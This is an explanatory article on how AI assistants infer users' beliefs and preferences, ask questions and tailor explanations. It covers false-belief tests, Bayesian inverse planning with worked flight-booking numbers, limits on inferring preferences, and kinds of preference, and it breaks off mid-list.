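# How AI systems model users' minds and preferences, ask for feedback and tailor their explanations

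## What theory of mind, preferences and explanations mean for an AI system

An AI assistant that acts for one particular person needs an estimate of what that person believes and wants, a way to correct the estimate, and a way to explain its actions. Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Lisbon". The request doesn't mention dates, budget, luggage or layovers, so the assistant has to guess. The user's calendar shows a meeting in Lisbon on Thursday morning, and on the last four trips the user flew direct and bought the airline's cheapest fare. The assistant picks a direct flight on Wednesday evening at the cheapest fare. Before paying, it asks the user whether that is right and explains that the flight lands the night before the meeting and that the only cheaper option has a stop in Madrid.

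The assistant has done three things there. Modelling means forming and updating an estimate of what the user believes and wants. Eliciting means getting information about the user's preferences by asking, proposing or observing. Explaining means giving the user the reasons for a choice in a form they can act on. None of them works well alone. The assistant needs a model to choose among the dozens of questions it could ask, and it needs the answers because otherwise the model is only a guess based on old trips. The explanation also depends on the model, since "It lands the night before your meeting" is a reason only for someone who has a meeting. It can also help correct the model, because a user who reads that reason can reply that the meeting has moved to Friday.

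Vague requests are common enough that researchers test how AI models handle them. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated travellers who start with an underspecified request, then reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight may mention only a packed schedule. In the main setting, Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the largest share of preferences through its own questions, about 26%. This result dates from mid-2025 and may not describe current models.

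A later benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), opens with a request similar to the Lisbon one, for a flight to New York. It separates the goal (get a flight) from the preferences (what makes one flight better than another), which can be hard to establish or satisfy. The user forgot to mention the dates, will compromise on layovers but not on price, and has a budget that no available flight meets. The user may also realise that they need checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. No direct question can reveal that last preference beforehand, because it does not exist yet. The agent has to describe options to learn what the user wants, which is probably the closest link between explaining and eliciting. In the travel tasks, again with simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every booking but met every preference in only 21% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but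 the gap between these figures makes a completed booking weak evidence that the user got what they wanted.

Current AI agents can explain options and ask for a user's approval. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter asked agents to find a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, then asked before buying. Meta's Muse found a cheaper fare in three minutes and explained that one option saved money but had a tight layover, while another left more time on the beach. A summary like this also works as a question, since the traveller's choice shows how they weigh money against time.

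Asking for approval has limits, though. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a purchase in which the customer approved a specific flight and fare, and any mismatch would have blocked the payment. This safeguard stops an agent from buying something the customer didn't approve, but it doesn't protect a customer who approves the wrong thing. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. The traveller could easily have approved that booking if the confirmation message had said only "hotel in Naples".

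### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees. They said an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions of what others will do. Leslie (1994) describes theory of mind as the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. For an assistant, this means attributing beliefs, wants and intentions to a user and using them to predict or explain the user's behaviour.

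Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, Sarah, four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. They froze each tape near its end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before moving it.

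The result is consistent with Sarah understanding that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. But Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment could not rule out explanations that require less understanding. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would do, which they called "empathy". On this reading, she understood what the actor wanted but inferred nothing about what the actor knew. An AI system can have the same limitation if it models what the user wants but treats the user as having the same information it has.

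To test whether an observer uses someone's beliefs to predict their behaviour, an experiment needs a case where the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, attribute this point to Daniel Dennett and other commentators. When the belief is true, the observer can predict the behaviour from the state of the world alone. For example, if the chocolate is in the basket and a hungry person is searching for it, the observer can guess that they will probably look in the basket without considering what they believe. Predictions based on the belief differ from predictions based on the world only when the belief is false.

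In the standard test of theory of mind, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket and, as Leslie (2000) points out, it depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief that it is still there. Most four-year-olds get this right, while younger children tend to point to the box, where the marble really is.

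Testers sometimes ask instead where Sally *thinks* the marble is. Explicit theory of mind is stating correctly what someone believes or wants, and applied theory of mind is using that belief or want to predict behaviour or choose an action. The difference matters for AI because a system could do the first and fail at the second.

A user booking a flight to Lisbon can make a mistake like Sally's. Suppose the airline's cheapest fare used to include a suitcase, but the airline dropped it last month and the user hasn't heard. The user will approve the cheapest fare and turn up at the airport with a suitcase. An assistant that tracks only the fare rules will take the approval to mean that the user wants to travel light. If the assistant also tracks what the user believes, it has reason to think the user wants to bring a suitcase and assumes the fare still includes one, and so has reason to mention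 the change before it books.

The false-belief test is a limited measure of theory of mind. Bloom and German argue that passing it also requires a child to follow the story, remember two locations and understand the question. Three-year-olds fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, in which nobody holds a false belief. They also cite an experiment by O'Neill in which two-year-olds asked a parent for help reaching a toy. The children were more likely to name the toy and gesture to its place if the parent had been out of the room when it was put on the shelf. Theory of mind therefore covers more than the test does, since these children adjusted to what a parent knew at an age when children fail the test. Failing the test, unlike passing it, may not be informative about a child's theory of mind.

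Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022), in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, describe a harder version of this test, in which an onlooker, Grace, watches everything and the child has to work out what Grace thinks Sally thinks. Assistants face this second-order problem too. For example, a user might leave out their travel dates because they think the assistant already knows them.

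Applied to an AI system, "theory of mind" refers to something the system can do and leaves open whether it has a mind. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers, see a "ravine" between scientific and engineering understanding of what theory of mind is, and ask whether its causal basis in animals matters for machines at all.

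### Reading emotions and predicting clicks

Software that labels a face or a message as "annoyed" does something related to theory of mind but much narrower. In *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) separate cognitive theory of mind, which deals with thoughts, beliefs and intentions, from affective theory of mind, which deals with feelings. Emotion recognition correlates with theory of mind in people, but they stress that theory of mind goes beyond it. If the Lisbon user answers "fine, whatever", an emotion classifier may correctly detect irritation, but the label does not show whether the price or the departure time caused it, or whether the user wrongly thinks this is the last seat.

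Predicting clicks is harder to separate from understanding users, because the two can look so alike. *Chimpanzee minds* calls the equivalent idea about apes the "behavioural abstraction hypothesis". A chimpanzee that has seen bristling hair and pursed lips before may form a category, "threat display", expect a charge to follow, and get out of the way. It can do this by predicting behaviour from past behaviour, whether or not it also thinks about the other animal's mental states. Likewise, a recommender that ranks flights by what similar customers clicked may correctly put the cheapest fare first without representing why anyone wants it.

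Langley and colleagues describe a practical test of this difference by Choudhury and others, in which a self-driving car had to deal with a human driver. One program treated the driver as roughly pursuing some unknown goal, inferred the goal and planned around it. Another trained a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The goal-based program needed far less data, and with little data it coped better when conditions changed. With enough data the direct predictor did better, and by a wide margin when the goal-based program's assumptions about the driver were badly wrong.

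Representing a user's wants therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions. An assistant with only four past trips to go on is in the low-data situation, while a travel site with millions of customers' clicks is in the high-data one. The comparison also covered only wants, whereas the suitcase example depends on a belief. Once the assistant mentions the new rule, the user may choose differently, and past clicks can't be used to predict this unless they happen to include clicks from people who had just heard the same news.

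### Preference, user model and explainable AI

A preference is how a user ranks or weights possible outcomes. For example, a user might care more about arriving on Wednesday than about saving €40. The user's instructions express only part of their preferences.

A user model is whatever a system represents about one user. It can be a line of text in a memory file, a probability distribution over what the user might want, or a pattern in the internal activations of a neural network. In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel give an example from SAMI, a program that suggests social contacts to students on an online degree at Georgia Tech. A student introduces themselves as a researcher in Atlanta who was born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location and recommends contacts based on it. In their proposed design, when the student objects, the program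 traces the error to the step that extracted the location, changes the entry to Atlanta, and tells the student what it misread and what it changed. The student's correction is elicited information, changing the entry is modelling, and the explanation lets the student check the repair.

The term "explainable AI" is used more loosely. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to mean that an agent reveals the underlying causes of its own or another agent's decisions. Williams and colleagues distinguish two aims: making the decision process less opaque and translating its outputs into something people can understand. Some methods explain a decision afterwards without considering who will read the explanation, but tailoring it requires a model of that person.

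People routinely tailor their explanations to the listener. Miller describes an experiment by Slugoski and others in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some heard that their listener already knew about George himself, and others that the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants changed their explanations accordingly, picking causes they thought the listener did not know. In the Lisbon example, a system that did the same would leave out the meeting, which the user knows about, and mention the suitcase.

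### Where the combination came from

Dialogue systems combined user modelling with explanation more than thirty years ago. Miller's main example is EDGE, which Alison Cawsey built in the early 1990s to explain complex principles, such as how a device works, through conversation. EDGE planned the content of an explanation separately from the structure of the conversation. It did this planning during the conversation, so a user could interrupt, discuss a side topic and then return to the main explanation.

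EDGE's user model covered what the user knew about the subject and their general level of expertise, and the program could update both during a conversation. Sometimes it asked whether the user knew a given thing. At other times it relied on cues, such as a request for clarification that showed a term was unfamiliar. From this evidence it inferred what else the user probably knew and adjusted the explanation to match. A system by Moore and Paris from about the same time went further by representing the intended effect of each statement on the listener's mental state, which helped it recover from misunderstandings. There is little evidence that any of this helped people. Cawsey's evaluation of EDGE was anecdotal, with a small group of users and no formal comparison. EDGE also taught people about devices and did not have to justify decisions of its own.

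The link between modelling users and eliciting their preferences has a different origin, in work on preference learning that drew on cognitive science. Langley and colleagues' review treats inferring preferences as one component of theory of mind. Much of the work they cover uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour, often by Bayesian inference. They also describe "assistance games", in which a person knows the objective and a robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible objectives. Because the robot plans its learning and actions together, it can come to ask questions when the answers are relevant, without being explicitly programmed to do so. Most of these systems inferred what people wanted but not what they believed, which is roughly the restricted theory of mind that Premack and Woodruff called empathy.

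Meanwhile, explainable AI researchers had largely stopped considering the person receiving the explanation. Miller notes that the newer research had not taken up the interactive explanation of Cawsey's generation, and he suspects the reason is the kind of system being explained. The early systems explained rules and logic, which people can follow fairly easily and which suit dialogue. The later ones had to simplify neural networks before explaining them.

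Language-model assistants again combine modeling the user, asking for feedback and explaining in one conversation. They do so through an approach that Langley and colleagues listed in 2022 under "a contrarian view", the idea that larger language models might acquire theory of mind without further help from cognitive science. EDGE based its explanations on an explicit record of what it assumed the user knew, so a designer could inspect the assumptions behind them. This is harder with a language model, which can produce the guess about Lisbon, the question and the stated reason as text from a single network. The stated reason may not match the process that picked the flight, and the degree to which it does is the explanation's fidelity.

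## Inferring what a user believes and wants from what the user does

An assistant has to infer what its user wants from what they do, such as which flights they book and which suggestions they ignore. A user who books the cheapest flight to Lisbon may care about price, but they may also have missed a faster flight further down the page or clicked on the wrong row. Bayesian theory of mind is a way to compare such explanations using probabilities. Cognitive scientists developed it to describe how people interpret one another, and an assistant can use the same calculation.

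### Bayesian theory of mind

Planning runs from wants to actions. Someone who has a goal and knows their surroundings can work out an efficient way to reach it. An observer sees only the actions and has to find the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning in reverse. Their method starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible goal before the person has done anything. It also needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for someone who has a particular goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

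P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable if the observed actions are more likely under that goal than under the others.

This version assumed that people know everything relevant about their surroundings, so it could not represent someone like Sally, who is wrong about where her marble is. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs that can be false. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this infer that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the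 building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

The model reaches the same conclusion in five steps:

1. Assign a starting probability to every combination of wants (how much the student likes each truck) and beliefs (what he expects to find in the far spot).
2. Work out what he can see from each position on his path.
3. Update his beliefs to fit what he sees. When he rounds the corner, he learns that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck.
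4. Calculate how probable each of his moves would be for someone with those wants and beliefs, given that walking costs effort.
5. Apply Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the combinations that made his whole path likely.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write this out for a single action:

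P(wants, beliefs, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, wants) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, wants, situation)

The last term is the prior, and the other terms describe seeing, learning and choosing. The student's path is unlikely if he likes Korean food best, because he would have stopped at the first truck, or if he likes Lebanese food best, because he would have stayed at the second. Without any hand-written rule about walking past trucks, the model therefore supports the remaining explanation, that he likes Mexican food best and had a belief that made the walk worthwhile.

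### The Boltzmann choice model

Step 4 depends on how reliably people choose what is best for them. If the model assumed that they always do, one wrong click would rule out the user's real preferences for good. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum instead treat people as "noisily rational", or Boltzmann-rational, which means that better options are more likely but never certain:

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options the person considers

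Here "value" means what the person expects to get from an option, given their beliefs. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely their choices follow those values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. If the value of one flight is 2 higher than that of the other, the traveller books the better one 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones because the probability of each choice depends on the difference in value between the options.

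The parameter β also controls how much an observer learns from one action. When β is high, a single choice is strong evidence of what someone wants, but an odd choice is very hard to explain. A low β makes almost any action plausible, so the observer learns slowly. Researchers can't measure a person's β directly. For the 2017 experiments, Baker and colleagues used 2.5 because that value best fit their participants' judgements.

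An assistant also can't separate β from the strength of the preference by watching choices like these. A traveller with β = 1 and a difference in value of 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 and a difference of 1. If a traveller books the cheap flight nearly every time, the assistant can't tell whether they care a lot about price or care moderately and choose carefully.

### A flight choice worked through

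Suppose a traveller values either price or speed, and the assistant starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. The traveller can choose a cheap flight or a fast one. The flight they prefer is worth 2 to them, the other is worth 0, and β is 1.

Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, a traveller who values price books the cheap flight with probability 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 88%, and one who values speed books it with probability 1 ÷ 8.39, or about 12%. After the traveller books the cheap flight, multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.44 for "values price" and 0.06 for "values speed". These add up to 0.50, so the probability of "values price" is now 0.44 ÷ 0.50, or 88%.

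The result becomes the prior for the next trip. If the traveller books the cheap flight again, the scores for the two hypotheses are 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.776 and 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014, and the probability of "values price" rises to about 98%, up from 50% before the first booking.

That confidence depends on an assumption about what the traveller knew. Suppose there was an even chance that they never saw the fast flight, perhaps because the website put it on a second page. In that case the cheap flight was the only option they considered, and they would have booked it whatever they valued. The assistant now has four hypotheses to weigh:

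| What the traveller values | Saw the fast flight? | Probability before | Chance of booking the cheap flight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | 25% | 88.1% | 29.4% |
| Speed | Yes | 25% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| Price | No | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed | No | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |

Adding the two "price" rows gives about 63%, compared with 88% from the simpler calculation. The booking is also evidence about the traveller's beliefs, raising the chance that they never saw the fast flight from 50% to 67%.

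More bookings may not show whether the traveller values price or just couldn't see the fast flight. If the same search filter hides the fast flight every time, a second cheap booking raises the probability that the traveller values price only to about 64%. After ten cheap bookings in a row, it falls to 56%. Even a traveller who values price would probably have booked the fast flight by mistake at least once in ten tries if they could see it, so the unbroken run mostly suggests that they couldn't. After the same ten bookings, an assistant that ignored the traveller's beliefs would be almost certain that they valued price.

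An assistant therefore has to model a user's beliefs even if it only needs to know what the user wants. The food-truck experiments suggest that people also take beliefs into account when they judge what someone wants. In the first of their two 2017 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of the student's walk in 73 different layouts. The participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The full model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for wants and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.72 for wants and about zero (−0.02) for beliefs.

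The evidence for beliefs is less clear than these figures suggest. A simple formula based on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the data, predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did much worse on wants. The full model did clearly better than the movement formula (0.91 against 0.61) in the second experiment, where participants had to use someone's path to work out the locations of three food carts that were hidden from them.

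Beliefs are probably harder to infer in general. As Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2011, someone who wants a drink moves their hand towards the glass, but no movement shows so directly what they think is in it. All these correlations measure how closely the model agreed with human observers. The student was a shape on a screen with no real wants, so the experiments can't show that the people or the model were right.

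The calculation extends to more realistic preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) discusses a flight recommendation task by Qiu and others in which each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and the user has a hidden weight for each feature. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability distribution over those weights and updates it after each of the user's choices. Researchers judge language models against this ideal assistant.

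The number of hypotheses grows quickly, however. The 2011 food-truck model allowed seven levels of liking for each of three trucks, giving 343 combinations before counting beliefs. Seven levels for each of ten flight features would give about 282 million. Langley and colleagues say that scale is a frequent problem for Bayesian models and that researchers have mostly tested them in quite simple settings.

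### Different wants that predict the same behaviour

The flight example was easy to solve because it allowed only four hypotheses. When more are allowed, very different states of mind can explain the same action equally well, partly because a strong desire can make up for a weak belief and vice versa. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he might have needed the book so badly that he went even though he was almost sure the library was closed. If he was carrying a book due back the next day, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box.

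Systematic errors cause a similar problem. Suppose a traveller always books the first flight in the list, and the website sorts by price. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so they should even out over time, but this traveller's habit never does. After two bookings, the assistant assigns 98% probability to a preference the traveller may not have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways like this, and that repeated errors lead any method that assumes random noise to wrong conclusions.

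Armstrong and Mindermann also prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a "planner", which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always connects the two. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more observations can't help.

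In the flight example, a traveller who values speed but has β = −1 tends to choose whichever flight is worse for them. They book the cheap flight 88% of the time, exactly as often as a traveller who values price and has β = 1. No record of bookings can distinguish the two, but an assistant should buy the first traveller the fast flight and the second the cheap one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that simplicity doesn't justify rejecting the perverse traveller as an explanation. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length, so a sensible account of someone's wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts may be even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to do precisely what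 they do and do it perfectly.

A sensible account, by contrast, would have to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes sensible accounts more complex, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. The result about opposites does not depend on this conjecture, though it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

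A system that acts on what it infers could do badly. If it assumes nothing about the person's rationality, then for any policy it follows, some possible reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

In practice, people constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. An assistant's designers have to supply similar assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is already one such assumption, and it ruled out the perverse traveller in the worked example.

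### Stronger assumptions, more varied evidence and asking

Assuming more about the kinds of mistakes people make can narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and others that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as valuing the near future too heavily. Suppose a user books 6 a.m. flights weeks ahead and then pays to change them the night before. A model that includes this bias can explain both actions with one stable set of preferences, whereas a model with only random noise explains this behavior poorly.

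Inferring that someone has changed their mind also requires assumptions. Baker and colleagues opened their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a fixed goal, have changed her goal, or have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a separate model for each explanation. In their first experiment, people judged where an animated figure was heading, and the model that allowed goals to change matched their judgements best.

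That model has a parameter for how likely the goal is to change after each action. If it is close to 0, old actions count about as much as new ones, and if it is close to 1, only the latest ones matter. An assistant must also decide how much weight to give older actions when a user who has booked four cheap flights books an expensive one.

Assumptions like these can be wrong, and a system cannot use Bayes' rule to find an explanation that its designer left out. More varied evidence can help it choose among the explanations the designer included. If the traveller still books the cheap flight when the website lists the fast one first, it becomes less likely that they always take the first result. A record that they opened the fast flight's details would show that they had seen it.

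Systems can also infer preferences from what users say. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an assistant that books flights from a user's spoken or written requests. It uses each request to infer lasting preferences, such as how much the user cares about the airline or the price. Over several bookings it updates a probability distribution over those preferences, so that it can later choose among new flights without instructions. The same words can mean different things in different contexts. If a user asks for "the morning one", the assistant can infer little about the user's price preferences if there is only one morning flight, but more if the user has passed over a cheaper afternoon flight.

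Varied evidence can also expose false beliefs. Langley and colleagues describe a method by Reddy and others that first observes a person on several tasks where the goal is already known. Any odd behaviour on those tasks must come from what the person believes about how things work. The program can then allow for those beliefs when it infers an unknown goal. An assistant could do this with the user who thinks the cheapest fare still includes a suitcase. If that user is known to need a suitcase on one trip and chooses that fare, the assistant can infer the false belief and reinterpret their other bookings. This works only because the goal was known independently of the user's choice. Varied evidence alone does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which already allows for every situation the person could be in.

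Asking the user is often the quickest way to tell which of the remaining explanations is right. In the worked example, the assistant could ask whether the traveller saw the fast flight. If they say yes, the probability that they value price rises from 63% to 88%. If they say no, it drops to 50%, and the booking gives no evidence about their preferences.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, built a system that chooses such questions by calculation. A language model, GPT-4, proposed eight yes-or-no questions about a list of ten products and judged which answers would fit each product. The system then asked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about which product the user wanted. In 150 shopping tasks with users simulated by GPT-4, the system did better after three questions than GPT-4 did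 after four of its own choosing. Even if each yes-or-no question halves the list, finding one product in ten takes up to four questions. Later models may choose good questions without this help.

Answers are behaviour too, so a system still has to interpret them. The shopping system assumed that answers would match the product descriptions, but real users misremember and misunderstand. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. Users who know that an assistant is learning from them may also choose their answers, or even their bookings, to teach it, and the basic Boltzmann model doesn't account for that.

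### Learning from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded demonstrations of someone performing a task and looks for a reward function that would explain them. An early version by Ng and Russell, which Langley and colleagues describe, assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Even with this assumption, more than one reward function can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

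Abbeel and Ng found a way to satisfy a user without identifying their exact preferences. Their program looks for a way of acting whose features match, on average, those of the demonstrator's behavior. For flights, this would mean making bookings with the same average price, duration and number of stops as the user's old ones. As long as the user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those features, the new bookings will satisfy them about as well as the old ones did, whatever the weights are. Many ways of booking would match the averages, so Ziebart and others proposed choosing the most random of them, the one with "maximum entropy". This leads back to the Boltzmann formula, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value.

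This approach works better for a skilled driver teaching a car to drive than for a traveller. Most versions assume that the demonstrator understands the situation about as well as possible, whereas Bayesian theory of mind infers the demonstrator's beliefs. The user with the outdated idea about suitcases would be a bad demonstrator, because a program that matched their past bookings would keep buying the fare without a suitcase, and this would count as success. The program also learns from a finished recording, so it cannot ask what the user thought they were buying.

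Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, also did away with the hand-written model of how people choose. They trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the next actions of simple software agents moving around small grids. One part of the network summarised an agent's character from its past behaviour, another summarised its current state of mind, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction. After training on many agents, the network could predict a new agent's behaviour from a few observations.

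ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian calculation when the agents moved at random according to fixed tendencies. In a version of the Sally–Anne test, it also learned that agents with limited vision would act on false beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists ToMnet's need for large amounts of training data as a limitation and describes a successor, ToMnet+, that predicted with over 80% accuracy where an agent wanted to go.

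The identification problem matters less when a system like ToMnet only has to predict behaviour, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour are equally useful. It matters more when the system has to help someone. ToMnet might correctly predict that a traveller will click on the first flight in the list, but an assistant also needs to know whether the traveller wants that flight.

Learning from data doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that their network, ToMnet, learned a prior suited to whichever kind of agent it had trained on, so the choice of training agents served as the designer's assumptions. They could also train ToMnet to report agents' beliefs explicitly, because they had built the agents to estimate where objects were. A network has no comparable record of human users' beliefs to learn from.

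### Where beliefs come from

Bayesian theory of mind explains fairly little about how people form beliefs. In the food-truck model, the student starts with some expectation and changes it when he sees a parking spot. Users also get beliefs from friends, adverts and old web pages, and they trust some of these sources more than others. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, argue that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given and leave out how people acquired them. They propose inferring a person's beliefs from the information that person encountered, the order in which it came, who it came from and how credible the source was.

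In their example, Sam sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If she has only the label to rely on, she believes the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend has already told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, she believes the friend. In the second case, an observer who considers only what Sam saw last would wrongly conclude that she believes the label. Similarly, whether the user with the suitcase still thinks the fare includes one may depend on whether they heard about the change from the airline or from a stranger on a forum, and whether they believed it.

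Gurney and Marsella represent this as a network of links between people, pieces of information and possible states of the world. The observer generates candidate networks one at a time, scores how well each explains the person's behaviour, and stops once it is confident enough. It then adopts the best candidate as its working explanation, whereas a Bayesian model would keep a probability for every possibility.

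The networks also distinguish a false belief from an absent one. An assistant should probably correct a traveller who wrongly thinks the fare includes a suitcase, but ask a traveller who has never thought about luggage whether they plan to bring a suitcase.

In this account, failed attempts also leave a "residue". If an observer keeps trying to explain Sam's behaviour by supposing that she thinks the bag contains pickles, and every version fits badly, the observer trusts that idea less in future. The distrust fades with time but never disappears completely. Bayesian updating also makes a failed hypothesis less probable, but enough later evidence can fully restore its probability.

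The claim that Bayesian models take beliefs as given fits the 2009 model, which assumed that people know their surroundings, but it is less fair to the later food-truck models, which infer the student's starting beliefs from his path and update them as he walks. A Bayesian model could also handle the trusted friend by including the probability that the friend would say "popcorn" if the bag held chocolate. Gurney and Marsella are more persuasive in arguing that existing models mostly don't do this, and that someone has to specify how. Their program shows that their definitions work together, but they leave several of the formulas open and have not yet tested the theory against human judgements, as Baker and colleagues did with theirs.

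## What counts as a user's preference, and how a system can change it

The calculations in the previous section assume that a user already has one set of preferences, which the assistant only has to find. But a user's words, choices and later judgements may conflict, and using the assistant may change what the user wants.

### Five things people call a preference

Suppose a user is writing a novel and asks an assistant for blunt criticism of each chapter. When the assistant points out that the dialogue is wooden, the user clicks thumbs-down. When it praises the atmosphere, they click thumbs-up. What this user prefers depends on what "preference" means:

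| Kind | What it is | What it suggests here |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What the user tells the assistant to do | Criticise this chapter bluntly |
| Stated preference | What the user says they want in general | Criticism, if they also say they hate flattery |
| Revealed preference | What the user's choices imply | Praise |
| Considered preference | What the user would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts | Criticism, if publishers would reject the book for its dialogue |
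| Interest | What is good for the user, whether or not they recognise it | Whatever helps them finish a better book |

Reflection doesn't always favour criticism. A beginner might think carefully and decide that they need encouragement to finish the first draft.

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which adds intentions, or what the user meant by an instruction. The novelist may have said "blunt" and meant "specific". Considered preferences can also include preferences about preferences. For example, the novelist may enjoy praise and wish they didn't need it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought such higher-order preferences were essential to being a person.

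An assistant that learns only from ratings would miss most of this. If we ignore the user's request and reuse the calculation and numbers from the flight example, two ratings that favour praise over criticism raise the probability that the user wants praise to 98%. But a rating may reflect how a reply felt instead of what the user wants. Suppose the assistant considers both equally likely and assumes that praise feels better to everyone by the same margin. Then no number of such ratings can raise the probability above two thirds, because people who want criticism but rate by feeling give the same ratings as people who want praise. The user's request for bluntness therefore remains useful evidence even after hundreds of ratings.

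### How Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to read a user's wants

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models simply to obey the literal instruction or to please the user. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, lists five things that Claude should pay attention to:

- **Immediate desires** are what the user wants from this exchange. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content rewritten.
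- **Final goals** are the reasons behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them.
- **Background desiderata** are standards the user might never think to mention, such as keeping the program in the same coding language.
- **Autonomy** is the user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way.
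- **Wellbeing** is the user's long-term flourishing, which Claude should consider without being paternalistic.

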